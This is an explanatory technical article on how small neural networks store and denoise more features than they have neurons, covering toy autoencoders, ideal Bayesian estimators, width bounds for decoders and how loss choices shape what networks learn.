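# How small neural networks denoise and estimate features in superposition, and how their algorithms are reverse-engineered

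## The problem of storing more features than neurons

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network tracks, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, and the network must remove that interference to recover which features are present and how strongly. Small trained networks can do this well. But training sets their weights without anyone specifying the method those weights carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards by analyzing the trained network.

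### Neurons, features and interference

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In this research, the function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The loss is most often the average squared error.

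A feature is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would recognise as a concept, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They had the third in mind as they wrote, but they called it slightly circular and did not commit to it. This difficulty disappears in a toy model, a small network trained on artificial data, because the experimenter chooses the features. The input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each number is one feature.

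On any given input, most feature amplitudes are zero. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write each amplitude as a product, xᵢ = uᵢaᵢ. The switch uᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the strength of the feature when the switch is on. On average, np of the n features are active at once. In one of their experiments, n is 10,000 and p is 0.005, so an average of 50 features are active. Features are sparse when p is small. Elhage and colleagues measure sparsity as 1 − p, so "90% sparsity" means that each feature is active on one input in ten.

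Inside the network, each feature has a direction. Suppose the layer has m neurons, so that its state is a point h in m-dimensional space. Feature i contributes its amplitude times a fixed vector wᵢ, and the state is the sum of these contributions, h = x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ. To read feature i back, the simplest method is to project h onto wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, the unwanted contribution of the other active features. If n is no larger than m, the directions can all be perpendicular, which makes every product wᵢ·wⱼ zero and removes the interference. This is impossible with more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of the squared overlaps between n directions of length one in m dimensions. Different weights can change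 which features overlap and the signs of the overlaps, but they cannot remove the overlap entirely.

Two facts help limit the interference. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so each overlap can be small in a wide layer. Also, only active xⱼ interfere with feature i, and few are active when p is small. Compressed sensing also relies on sparsity, which often makes it possible to recover a list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries.

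Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but it is not the only possible one. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, each represented by its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Whether features are in superposition depends on how much their directions overlap, which cannot be determined from the responses of individual neurons alone.

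### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal mechanisms produce its behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step. The network's algorithm may not resemble what a person would do. For example, one small network that had learned modular addition turned out to use a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

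Superposition complicates the first step of reverse-engineering a network, which is dividing it into parts that can be understood separately. Neurons are the obvious parts, but in a large language model a neuron seems rarely to correspond to one clean feature. Worse, researchers have no list of the model's true features against which to check a proposed decomposition. They do have that list for a toy model, so they can measure exactly how well the network recovers any given feature, predict what will happen after disabling a neuron, or build a replacement by hand from the proposed algorithm and compare its performance with the original's.

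Conclusions drawn from toy models may not apply to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues warn that limiting the field to small models risks producing methods that fail in realistic settings. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about their own results, calling it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to occur there but were much less sure about the geometric patterns they found.

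### The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The version that Elhage and colleagues studied has n inputs, m hidden values and n outputs:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The encoder is a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where column i is the direction wᵢ. The decoder turns the hidden values back into estimates of the features. It is the transpose of W, so each feature is read along the same direction it was written. The n-by-n matrix WᵀW describes how these directions are arranged, and its entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. The diagonal entries give the strength with which each feature is recovered, and the off-diagonal entries are interference between features. The loss is the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. Active features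 have amplitudes distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear. Linear networks of this shape have long been known to do best by keeping the m most important features (more exactly, the m principal components of the data) and dropping the others. Storing more than m features never helps, however sparse the features are.

With the ReLU in place, sparsity changes what the network learns. In the best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of decreasing importance in two hidden dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and still leaves out the least important feature. At 90% it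 stores all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon. Models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 behaved similarly. As sparsity increased, their less important features entered superposition first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

The group then made all features equally important and trained a model with n = 400 and m = 30. They computed the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied, and the values clustered at ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ⅖ for pentagons and ¾ for tetrahedra. They suspected that some of this was "too elegant to be true" and peculiar to the toy model. When n and m are both large, symmetry arguments can also be used to work out what the autoencoder does.

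### Two features on one neuron

The antipodal pair is simple enough to work out by hand. Let n = 2 and m = 1, with feature directions +1 and −1 and zero bias. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Outputs | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0 | 0.50 |
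| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.72 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly at any amplitude, even though the interference is as large as the signal. For example, feature 1 at amplitude 0.8 contributes −0.8 to the readout of feature 2. Amplitudes in this task are never negative, so a negative readout can only be interference, and the ReLU sets it to zero without removing any signal. This is why trained autoencoders tend to learn arrangements in which the overlaps are negative.

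When both features are active, they cancel. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the first output is a₁ − a₂, which is too small by a₂, and the second output is zero when it should be a₂. The total squared error is 2a₂², or in general twice the square of the smaller amplitude. If the amplitudes are equal, the hidden value and both outputs are zero. No decoder can fully correct this error, because different inputs produce the same hidden value. A hidden value of 0.3 may come from feature 1 alone at 0.3, from the pair 0.8 and 0.5, or from any other pair with the same difference. A decoder can at most make the best guess given how probable each case is, and the theory of ideal estimators gives that guess.

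Whether sharing a neuron reduces error depends on how often both features are active at once. If each is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for features that are either off or on with amplitude 1. The error is 2p² if the features share the neuron, and p if the neuron represents only feature 1 and feature 2 is always estimated as off. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below ½, and its relative advantage grows without limit as p shrinks.

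With amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller of two active amplitudes averages 1/6, so the shared neuron has an expected error of p²/3. A neuron dedicated to one feature does a little better than before, because the autoencoder can use its bias to output the dropped feature's average value, p/2, which reduces the error to p/3 − p²/4. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.0033, about nine times smaller than the dedicated neuron's 0.031. If both features are always active (p = 1), sharing gives an error of 0.33, against 0.083 for the dedicated neuron.

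Elhage and colleagues tested this comparison by training networks with two features and one hidden dimension over a grid of sparsities and relative importances, with ten networks for each point. The learned solution jumped abruptly from one arrangement to another, roughly where the calculated losses of the candidates cross, and they called this a phase change. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original work, which identifies a regime the candidates did not cover. When the features are dense and both important, the two weights can be nearly equal and have the same sign, so the neuron stores something like the sum of the features.

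The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. A linear decoder estimates x₁ as a multiple of the hidden value h = x₁ − x₂, plus a constant. For independent features of equal variance, the squared correlation between x₁ and h is exactly ½, so the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however small p is. The ReLU decoder explains nearly all of the variance from the same h as p goes to zero. If a linear decoder recovers a feature poorly, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is missing from the hidden layer.

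The same reasoning applies to three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each pair overlaps by −½, so any one feature is recovered exactly when it is alone, but all three at equal amplitude cancel to zero. In a pentagon of five features, each feature has two distant neighbours with an overlap of −0.81 and two near neighbours with an overlap of +0.31. When one feature is active alone at amplitude 1, the ReLU removes the negative readings for its distant neighbours but lets through a reading of 0.31 for each near neighbour, where the correct value is 0. A negative bias fixes this by pushing small positive readings below zero, so that the ReLU removes them too.

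### Where the nonlinearity sits

The autoencoder's hidden layer is linear, and its ReLUs are at the output, one for each feature. The only difficulty is storing the features in m numbers, since each feature then has its own nonlinear unit to clean it up. The individual hidden values mean little, because replacing W by OW, for any rotation O, leaves the matrix WᵀW unchanged and so doesn't affect what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore prefer to call the components of such a layer "dimensions" and keep the word "neuron" for layers where an activation function singles out the axes.

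The other architecture puts the nonlinearity in the narrow layer:

h = ReLU(W_in x)

y = W_out h

The encoder W_in maps n features to m neurons, and the decoder W_out maps the m neurons to n outputs. If the task requires a nonlinear function of every feature, the network has to compute n functions with only m ReLUs, where m < n. It must either share neurons among features, which researchers call computation in superposition, or use the naive solution, which gives each of m features its own neuron and ignores the other n − m.

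Moving the ReLU to the hidden layer is not enough to make the problem interesting. Elhage and colleagues first trained a network with a hidden ReLU layer to reproduce its input, and training produced ways around the nonlinearity where possible. When the network had hidden biases, they all became positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. Without biases but with enough features, the network approximated a linear function by averaging over many features.

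Computing the absolute value of each feature, with amplitudes from −1 to 1, is a task that needs the nonlinearity. The standard method is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, and a network with six neurons learned this solution for three features. With 100 features and 40 neurons, once the features were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

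In one such network they found a trick they named asymmetric superposition. A neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its value to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right size, but B also leaks into A's output at a quarter of its amplitude, and A leaks into B's output at four times its amplitude. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output exactly when A leaks into it, which makes the interference negative. This model also has a ReLU at the output, which removes the negative interference.

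A more recent example drops the output ReLU, so only the hidden neurons are nonlinear. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) train a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 features. They set p = 0.02, so two features are active on average. The naive solution computes the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and outputs zero for the other 50. Whether training converges to this solution depends on details of the task and the loss.

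Theoretical results suggest that computing with features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues recount a result of Adler and Shavit for on/off features. If only a few features are active at once, storing n of them takes a width that grows with log n. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can compute any member of certain families of n logical functions needs a width of at least the order of √(n log n). That bound applies to a network that can handle the whole family, so a network specialised for one function may need less.

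### Which features, and how strongly

Recovering features from interference requires deciding which features are active and estimating their amplitudes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separates these tasks in the sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for features inside a language model by reconstructing the model's activations from a small number of learned directions. A standard encoder does both tasks with the same numbers: an output above zero means that the feature is present, and the size of the output is the estimated amplitude. Training penalizes the total amplitude to keep the number of active features low, which helps detection but makes the estimates too small. In the paper's simplest example, with a penalty of weight 1, a feature whose true amplitude is 1 is reconstructed as ½. The gated encoder uses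 one part to decide which features are active and another to estimate their amplitudes, and the penalty applies only to the first part.

The same conflict arises in the pentagon without any penalty. Suppose a lone active feature, at any amplitude up to 1, must never trigger a false reading in its neighbours, and amplitude 1 must be read as 1. Both conditions hold if the directions are lengthened until |wᵢ|² is 1.45, which raises the overlap between near neighbours to 0.45, and the bias is set to −0.45. A lone feature at amplitude 1 then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its near neighbours read 0. But a feature at amplitude 0.5 reads 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0. With a single ReLU per output, preventing false readings makes weak features less accurate. Training produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias, somewhat longer directions, and a little remaining positive interference.

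Some tasks require a network to identify the active features but not to estimate their strengths. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson trained a small network whose input mixes a few active items at random positive strengths, and whose target is equal probability for each active item and zero for the rest. The target doesn't depend on the strengths, so the network should remove their effect from its output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network also receives sparse inputs of varying strength, but its target for a positive feature is the feature's strength, so an output that identifies the right feature but gets its strength wrong still counts as an error.

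## What an ideal denoiser would do

### A feature that is on or off

The simplest denoising problem has a single feature, which is either off (0) or on (1). It is on with probability p. The decoder receives only y, the feature's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of the feature's value over all the cases that could have produced this y, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the posterior mean, and no decoder of any form can achieve a lower expected squared error. For an on/off feature it equals the probability that the feature is on, which follows from Bayes' rule:

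P(on | y) = p·exp(−(y−1)²/(2σ²)) / [p·exp(−(y−1)²/(2σ²)) + (1−p)·exp(−y²/(2σ²))]

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator, and using (y−1)² − y² = 1 − 2y, gives

x̂(y) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)·exp((1−2y)/(2σ²)))

This is an S-shaped curve. It passes through one half where the exponential exactly cancels the factor (1−p)/p, at

y = 1/2 + σ²·ln((1−p)/p)

If on and off are equally likely, the halfway point is 1/2, and the ideal denoiser is a soft version of rounding. For a rare feature the halfway point is higher, and it rises with the noise. With p = 0.01, it is about 0.55 at σ = 0.1 and about 0.91 at σ = 0.3. The curve also becomes less steep as the noise increases, climbing from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of 0.04 at σ = 0.1 and 0.40 at σ = 0.3.

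At σ = 0.3, ordinary rounding would do badly. Among 100 features, of which one is active on average, its cutoff of 1/2 gives 4.7 false detections and 0.95 correct ones. Raising the cutoff to 0.91 reduces the false detections to 0.11 but misses 39% of the active features. Even for a reading of exactly 1, the ideal estimate is only 0.72. Once σ exceeds about 0.33, a reading of 1 is more likely to come from an inactive feature than from an active one.

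### Detection and shrinkage

If an active feature can have any amplitude a, the posterior mean becomes a product, because the inactive case contributes zero to the average:

x̂(y) = P(active | y) · E[a | y, active]

The first factor is detection. The second estimates the amplitude on the assumption that the feature is active, and usually moves the reading toward typical amplitudes, which is called shrinkage. Both have simple formulas when amplitudes are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². As *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019) sets out, the distribution of the feature after the observation has the same form as before it, with a new probability of being active and a new mean and variance. The new mean is y·τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the probability is

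P(active | y) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)·√(1 + τ²/σ²)·exp(−y²τ²/(2σ²(σ² + τ²))))

For p = 0.01, σ = 0.3 and τ = 1, the two factors behave very differently:

| Reading y | Probability active | Amplitude if active | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.996 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 2.0 | above 0.999 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Shrinkage removes the same 8% from every reading, while detection removes nearly all of a weak reading and almost none of a strong one, with a smooth transition in between. *Resolution-Adaptive Compact-Support Priors for Bayesian Wavelet Denoising* (2026) proves for a related family of distributions that the estimate is a continuous, nondecreasing function of the reading, and that it is usually nonzero except at y = 0, even though an inactive feature is exactly zero.

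The same estimate has a second form, which *Trainable ISTA for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2018) uses: x̂(y) = y + σ²·(d/dy) ln P(y), where P(y) is the overall probability density of readings. The correction to each reading depends only on how common nearby readings are. Plotted for p = 0.1 and noise variances of 0.2 and 0.8, the curve looks like a smoothed version of soft thresholding, which moves every reading toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the weak ones to zero. A ReLU with a negative bias does the same to positive readings. When the noise is low, the resemblance fails because the ideal estimator leaves strong readings nearly unchanged, while a single ReLU still reduces them by the size of its bias.

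The right amount of shrinkage depends on the distribution of amplitudes. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) compares Gaussian amplitudes with Laplace amplitudes, which take large values more often. When typical amplitudes are small, assuming a Gaussian shrinks large observations more than assuming a Laplace distribution does. With the toy autoencoder's uniform amplitudes, the ideal denoiser shrinks readings in the middle of the range very little, but weak features are still hard to detect. At p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a reading must reach about 0.35 before the feature is more likely active than not. An active feature of amplitude 0.2 typically gives an estimate below 0.01.

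Posterior means also give the best estimates when two features share a neuron with opposite signs. The hidden value is then h = x₁ − x₂, and a positive h can occur with only the first feature active or with both. For uniform amplitudes, the probability that both are active is p(1−h)/(1−ph), and when they are, the second amplitude averages (1−h)/2. At p = 0.1 and h = 0.3, this probability is 0.07, and the posterior means of x₁ and x₂ are 0.325 and 0.025. The ReLU decoder's outputs of 0.3 and 0 are close to these values.

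With many overlapping features, the ideal decoder must consider every possible set of active features. *A Fast Non-Gaussian Bayesian Matching Pursuit Method for Sparse Reconstruction* (2012) gives the estimate as a sum of each set's best estimate, weighted by that set's probability. 100 features form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four, so practical decoders approximate the sum.

### Interference as noise

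In a network without added noise, interference plays the part of the noise. Suppose that the n feature directions are random and of length one. The overlap of any two then has mean 0 and variance 1/m. If k = np on/off features are active on average, the interference in each readout has variance close to k/m. Substituting this for σ² puts the half-way point at 1/2 + (k/m)·ln((1−p)/p), which reaches 1 when

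m = 2k·ln((1−p)/p) ≈ 2k·ln(n/k)

Below this width, a reading of 1 is more likely to come from interference than from a feature. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.005, the width is about 530. The expression k log(n/k) also appears in compressed sensing, and Guo and colleagues found that the critical width at which their autoencoder starts to represent all features scales the same way.

The substitution treats the interference as Gaussian, which is reasonable for random directions in a wide layer. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested a Gaussian approximation with 40,000 trials for each combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features, and 64 to 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, the predicted failure rate converged to the observed one. But unlike true noise, interference is always the same for the same active features,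 because the directions are fixed. A decoder that uses all the readings together can therefore estimate part of the interference and subtract it, which is impossible when each reading is processed separately.

### Why squared error favours small outputs

A linear decoder has no means of detection. It can only multiply every reading by the same gain s, so that x̂ᵢ = s·wᵢ·h. Averaged over random directions, its expected squared error is

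E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] = E[xᵢ²]·((1−s)² + s²(n−1)/m)

The first term in the bracket is the error from shrinking the feature itself, and the second is the interference that gets through. The sum is smallest at

s = 1/(1 + (n−1)/m) ≈ 1/(1 + n/m)

With three times as many features as neurons, the best gain is s = 1/4, so the decoder keeps a quarter of each amplitude. This reduces the error by only 25% compared with returning zero for every feature. Full gain (s = 1) would give three times the error of returning zero.

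Better directions help a little. Shi and colleagues show that, for features with mean 0 and equal variance, no choice of directions and linear decoder can explain more than a fraction m/n of the total variance. Directions that cover all dimensions of the space evenly, called a tight frame, reach this limit with a decoder gain of m/n. At n/m = 3, the decoder then keeps a third of each amplitude and leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained.

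The formula for s does not contain the probability p. The signal and the interference come from the same active features, so p multiplies both equally and cancels. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows that the best weights, like the best gain, do not depend on p. For amplitudes distributed symmetrically around zero, a linear autoencoder lowers the loss by p·μ₂·tr(2A − A²) compared with returning zero, where A = WᵀW and μ₂ is the mean squared amplitude of an active feature. Since p only scales this quantity, the same weights maximize it for every p.

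A nonlinearity in the wrong place may not help either. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a shallow autoencoder that compresses sparse Gaussian data to single bits. They proved that gradient descent converges to a solution that ignores the sparsity and performs as if the data were not sparse. They also proved that adding a denoising function to the architecture reduces the loss.

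Minimizing squared error does not by itself require small outputs, however. When σ is 0.1, the ideal squared-error estimate of an on/off feature with a reading of 1 is almost exactly 1. Outputs shrink when the decoder cannot separate signal from interference because the readings are too noisy or its form is too restricted. Returning a small value everywhere then gives the lowest squared error the decoder can achieve, since most of the correct values are zero.

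### What a threshold gains from sparsity

A ReLU with a negative bias outputs zero for an inactive feature unless the interference exceeds the threshold. The variance of the interference is np/m, so making features rarer reduces the interference without changing the amplitude of an active feature. For on/off features with n/m = 3 and a threshold of 1/2, the Gaussian approximation puts 18% of inactive features above the threshold at p = 0.1, 0.2% at p = 0.01, and practically none at p = 0.001. A linear decoder leaves three quarters of the signal's mean square unexplained at all three values of p.

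Power functions similarly shrink small readings, since cubing 0.1 gives 0.001. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyzed decoders that raise each reading to an odd power r, with more than mʳ features. In the very sparse regime, the improvement over returning zero is of order p·mʳ, compared with p·m without superposition or with a linear decoder. For a cubic function, "very sparse" means p below about 1/m³, or one in a thousand for a layer of 10 neurons. At higher p, their upper and lower bounds no longer match.

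*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares thresholding with linear readouts for m² on/off features with random directions in m dimensions. If the number of active features, k, is at most a small constant times m/log m, thresholding the readings at 1/2 recovers a random active set exactly, with probability at least 1 − m⁻¹⁰ in large layers. Every linear readout with full gain has an average squared error of at least about k/(2m) per feature. This bound depends on the full-gain requirement, because returning zero everywhere is useless but has a far smaller average squared error of k/m² per feature. The paper notes that it judges thresholding by exact recovery and linear readouts by squared error, and that neither criterion dominates the other in general.

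### How much width each decoder needs

The layer width needed to recover k active features out of n depends on the decoder. It depends just as much on whether the decoder must succeed for every possible active set or only for most of them.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied the strictest version of the problem for a linear decoder, in which a single fixed matrix must estimate every feature to within ε for every set of up to k active features and all amplitudes between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k²·log n is enough for fixed ε. Their construction uses random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so the interference from k features adds up to less than ε even when it all has the same sign. Overlaps that small require a width proportional to (k/ε)², which explains the k² in the bound.

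Their lower bound, of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k), shows that the required width grows nearly quadratically in k however the features are arranged. If the layer is too narrow, some feature has large overlaps with at least 2k others. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces too much interference. The bound still holds if the decoder reads each feature along a different direction from the one used to store it.

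Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this limit. For on/off features and k below √n, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any decoder that applies an increasing function to each linear reading. Such a function cannot change the order of two readings, so if its outputs separate active from inactive cases, a threshold on the original readings would too.

The requirement becomes much milder if the decoder need not handle the worst case. Interfering contributions then have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. Vompa shows that for random directions, and any one active set chosen without regard to them, a linear decoder achieves error below ε on all features with probability at least 1 − δ if there is no added noise and

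m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

With k = 5, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 580 neurons. The worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 4,600. Doubling k raises the first figure to 1,160 and the second to 18,400, which is more than the number of features. Any observation noise must shrink in proportion to 1/√(log n) as n grows, because more features make it more likely that at least one reading will be wrong.

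This guarantee is compatible with the poor performance of linear decoders under squared error, because errors below 0.5 on each of 10,000 features can add up to a large total. With 580 neurons and full gain, the total squared error is about 17 times that of returning zero everywhere. The readings contain enough information to identify the active features, but turning them into accurate estimates requires a threshold.

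Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyze such a threshold in the autoencoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b) with on/off features. Their bias for random inputs is

bᵢ = −|wᵢ|²/2 − p·Σ_{j≠i} wᵢ·wⱼ

This subtracts half the signal and the average interference. For evenly spread directions with small overlaps, it recovers the whole active set with high probability when k is well below m/log n. The ideal threshold also includes the term (k/m)·ln((1−p)/p), but this is close to zero in this regime, so a threshold at half the signal loses little.

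If the same autoencoder must work for every active set, it can handle only about √m active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion. For each feature, the sum of the k largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of the k−1 largest negative ones must be less than |wᵢ|². For 50 directions with equal-sized overlaps in 25 dimensions, the guarantee holds for at most three active features. In the paper's illustration of such an arrangement, however, the decoder correctly recovers a set of six.

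Compressed sensing guarantees recovery for every active set at a small width, but it needs a more elaborate decoder. Basis pursuit, the classical method, picks the feature vector x′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Wx′ = h. A width of order k·log(n/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse vector exactly, provided W approximately preserves the length of every sparse vector. Suitable random matrices satisfy this condition, called restricted isometry. Small pairwise overlaps can guarantee recovery only for much smaller k.

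Basis pursuit and related methods correct their estimates repeatedly. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its fitted contribution from h, and repeats the search on what remains. Each subtraction removes that feature's interference with the readings of other features. A decoder with one ReLU per output can't do this because it makes only one pass.

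| Decoder | Must succeed on | Width | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every set of k features | at least order (k²/log k)·log(n/k); order k²·log n suffices | amplitudes in [−1, 1], fixed error ε |
| Linear | any one set, with high probability | order k·log n suffices | random directions, bounded amplitudes, fixed ε |
| Linear plus ReLU | every set of k features | at least order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) | on/off features, k < √n |
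| Linear plus ReLU | random sets, with high probability | somewhat more than order k·log n suffices | on/off features, evenly spread directions, small overlaps |
| Sparse optimization | every set of k features, exactly | order k·log(n/k) suffices | restricted isometry, W known |

### How the loss changes the best estimate

The posterior mean is optimal only for squared error. Dytso, Bustin and colleagues (2016), in *On the Minimum Mean $p$-th Error in Gaussian Noise Channels*, derived the best estimate when the loss is the error raised to another power, r. For an on/off feature with probability q of being active given the reading, the expected loss of an estimate c is q(1−c)ʳ + (1−q)cʳ. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for r above 1,

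c/(1−c) = (q/(1−q))^(1/(r−1))

Squared error leaves the odds q/(1−q) unchanged. Fourth-power error takes their cube root, which moves every estimate toward 1/2, so a feature with a 1% chance of being active gets an estimate of 0.18 instead of 0.01. The S-shaped curve keeps its halfway point but becomes a third as steep. The exponent r matters less for shrinkage. Dytso and colleagues show that if a feature is certainly active and its amplitude is Gaussian, the same linear shrinkage is best for every r of at least 1.

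Fourth-power error also penalizes dropping a feature heavily. An error of 0.2 counts 1/25 as much as an error of 1 under squared error, but 1/625 as much under fourth-power error, so many small errors become preferable to a few complete misses. This changes the best gain even for a linear decoder. With 3,000 on/off features, 1,000 random dimensions and p = 0.01, the best gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.61, and it rises further as p falls. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this loss to train a network that appears to compute all 100 features with its 50 neurons.

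A reweighted squared error multiplies the loss on active features by a factor λ. The ideal estimator then multiplies the odds by λ, which moves the half-way point to 1/2 + σ²·ln((1−p)/(λp)). Choosing λ = (1−p)/p cancels the effect of rarity and returns the half-way point to 1/2. In the same linear example, λ = 99 raises the best gain to 0.94. Reweighting also causes more false detections. In *A Tale of Three Theories*, Vaintrob rebalanced the loss of a sparse denoising network because plain squared error encouraged it to return zero.

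| Loss | Ideal output for an on/off feature | Output at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | q | 0.10 |
| Fourth-power error | odds replaced by their cube root | 0.32 |
| Squared error, active cases weighted by λ = 99 | odds multiplied by 99 | 0.92 |
| Binary cross-entropy | q | 0.10 |

For an output c, binary cross-entropy is −ln c when the feature is active and −ln(1−c) when it is not. Its ideal output is the same as for squared error, but it penalizes missed active features more heavily. When a feature is active, an output of zero gives a squared error of at most 1, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as the output approaches zero. Training with cross-entropy therefore puts more pressure on a network that cannot reach the ideal to avoid missing active features.

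Softmax cross-entropy also changes the ideal output. Softmax turns the n outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, so a network cannot lower its loss by making all of them small. Adding the same constant to every output before the softmax has no effect, so only the differences between outputs matter. If the target gives equal shares to the active features, as in Gibson's task, the ideal softmax output for each feature is its expected share given the readings.

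## Choosing the training task and checking that neurons are shared

Whether a trained network shares neurons depends on the loss, the input distribution, any added noise, the position of the nonlinearity, the ratio n/m, and whether a residual connection carries the input past the neurons to the output. The experimenter chooses all of these, and a poor choice can remove superposition from the experiment or produce a network that only seems to compute in superposition.

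### Choices that remove superposition

Superposition stops being worthwhile when inputs are dense, and correlated features can have a similar effect. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on six features in three pairs. Paired features were always active together but had independent amplitudes. When p was below about 0.05, the networks stored all six features in a hexagon. At higher p, the pairs began to collapse: the network stored the sum of the two amplitudes and lost their difference. Between about 0.25 and 0.5, all three pairs had collapsed, so the networks stored three features instead of six.

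An antipodal pair would not work if amplitudes ran from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, because a hidden value of −0.5 could then come from feature 1 at −0.5 or from feature 2 at 0.5.

Noise can either discourage or cause the sharing of neurons. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compares versions of the toy autoencoder with and without superposition. The version with superposition did better on clean data but worse when 90% of the training labels were noisy or when the validation inputs contained Gaussian noise. However, according to a summary in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues found that random initial weights, regularization and noisy neurons can all put several features on one neuron. This can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so shared neurons don't prove that the network had too few.

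The ratio n/m limits how much a network can gain by sharing neurons. At n/m = 1.1, the naive solution drops only one feature in eleven, which leaves little room for improvement. Elhage and colleagues found that once n is much larger than m, the exact number of features stops mattering in their autoencoder.

### A loss that ignores false readings

Under squared error, a linear autoencoder never benefits from storing more than m features. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein obtained a different result by changing the task and the loss. They removed the ReLU from the autoencoder and gave it 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with an amplitude between 0 and 1. Other features could be active at amplitudes up to 0.1. The loss was the squared error at the target's output alone.

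To test the trained network, they activated each feature by itself and checked whether the output for that feature was the largest. In one run, 31 of the 100 features passed when other features had been active on more than 99% of the training examples. When no other features were active during training, more than 50 passed fairly easily.

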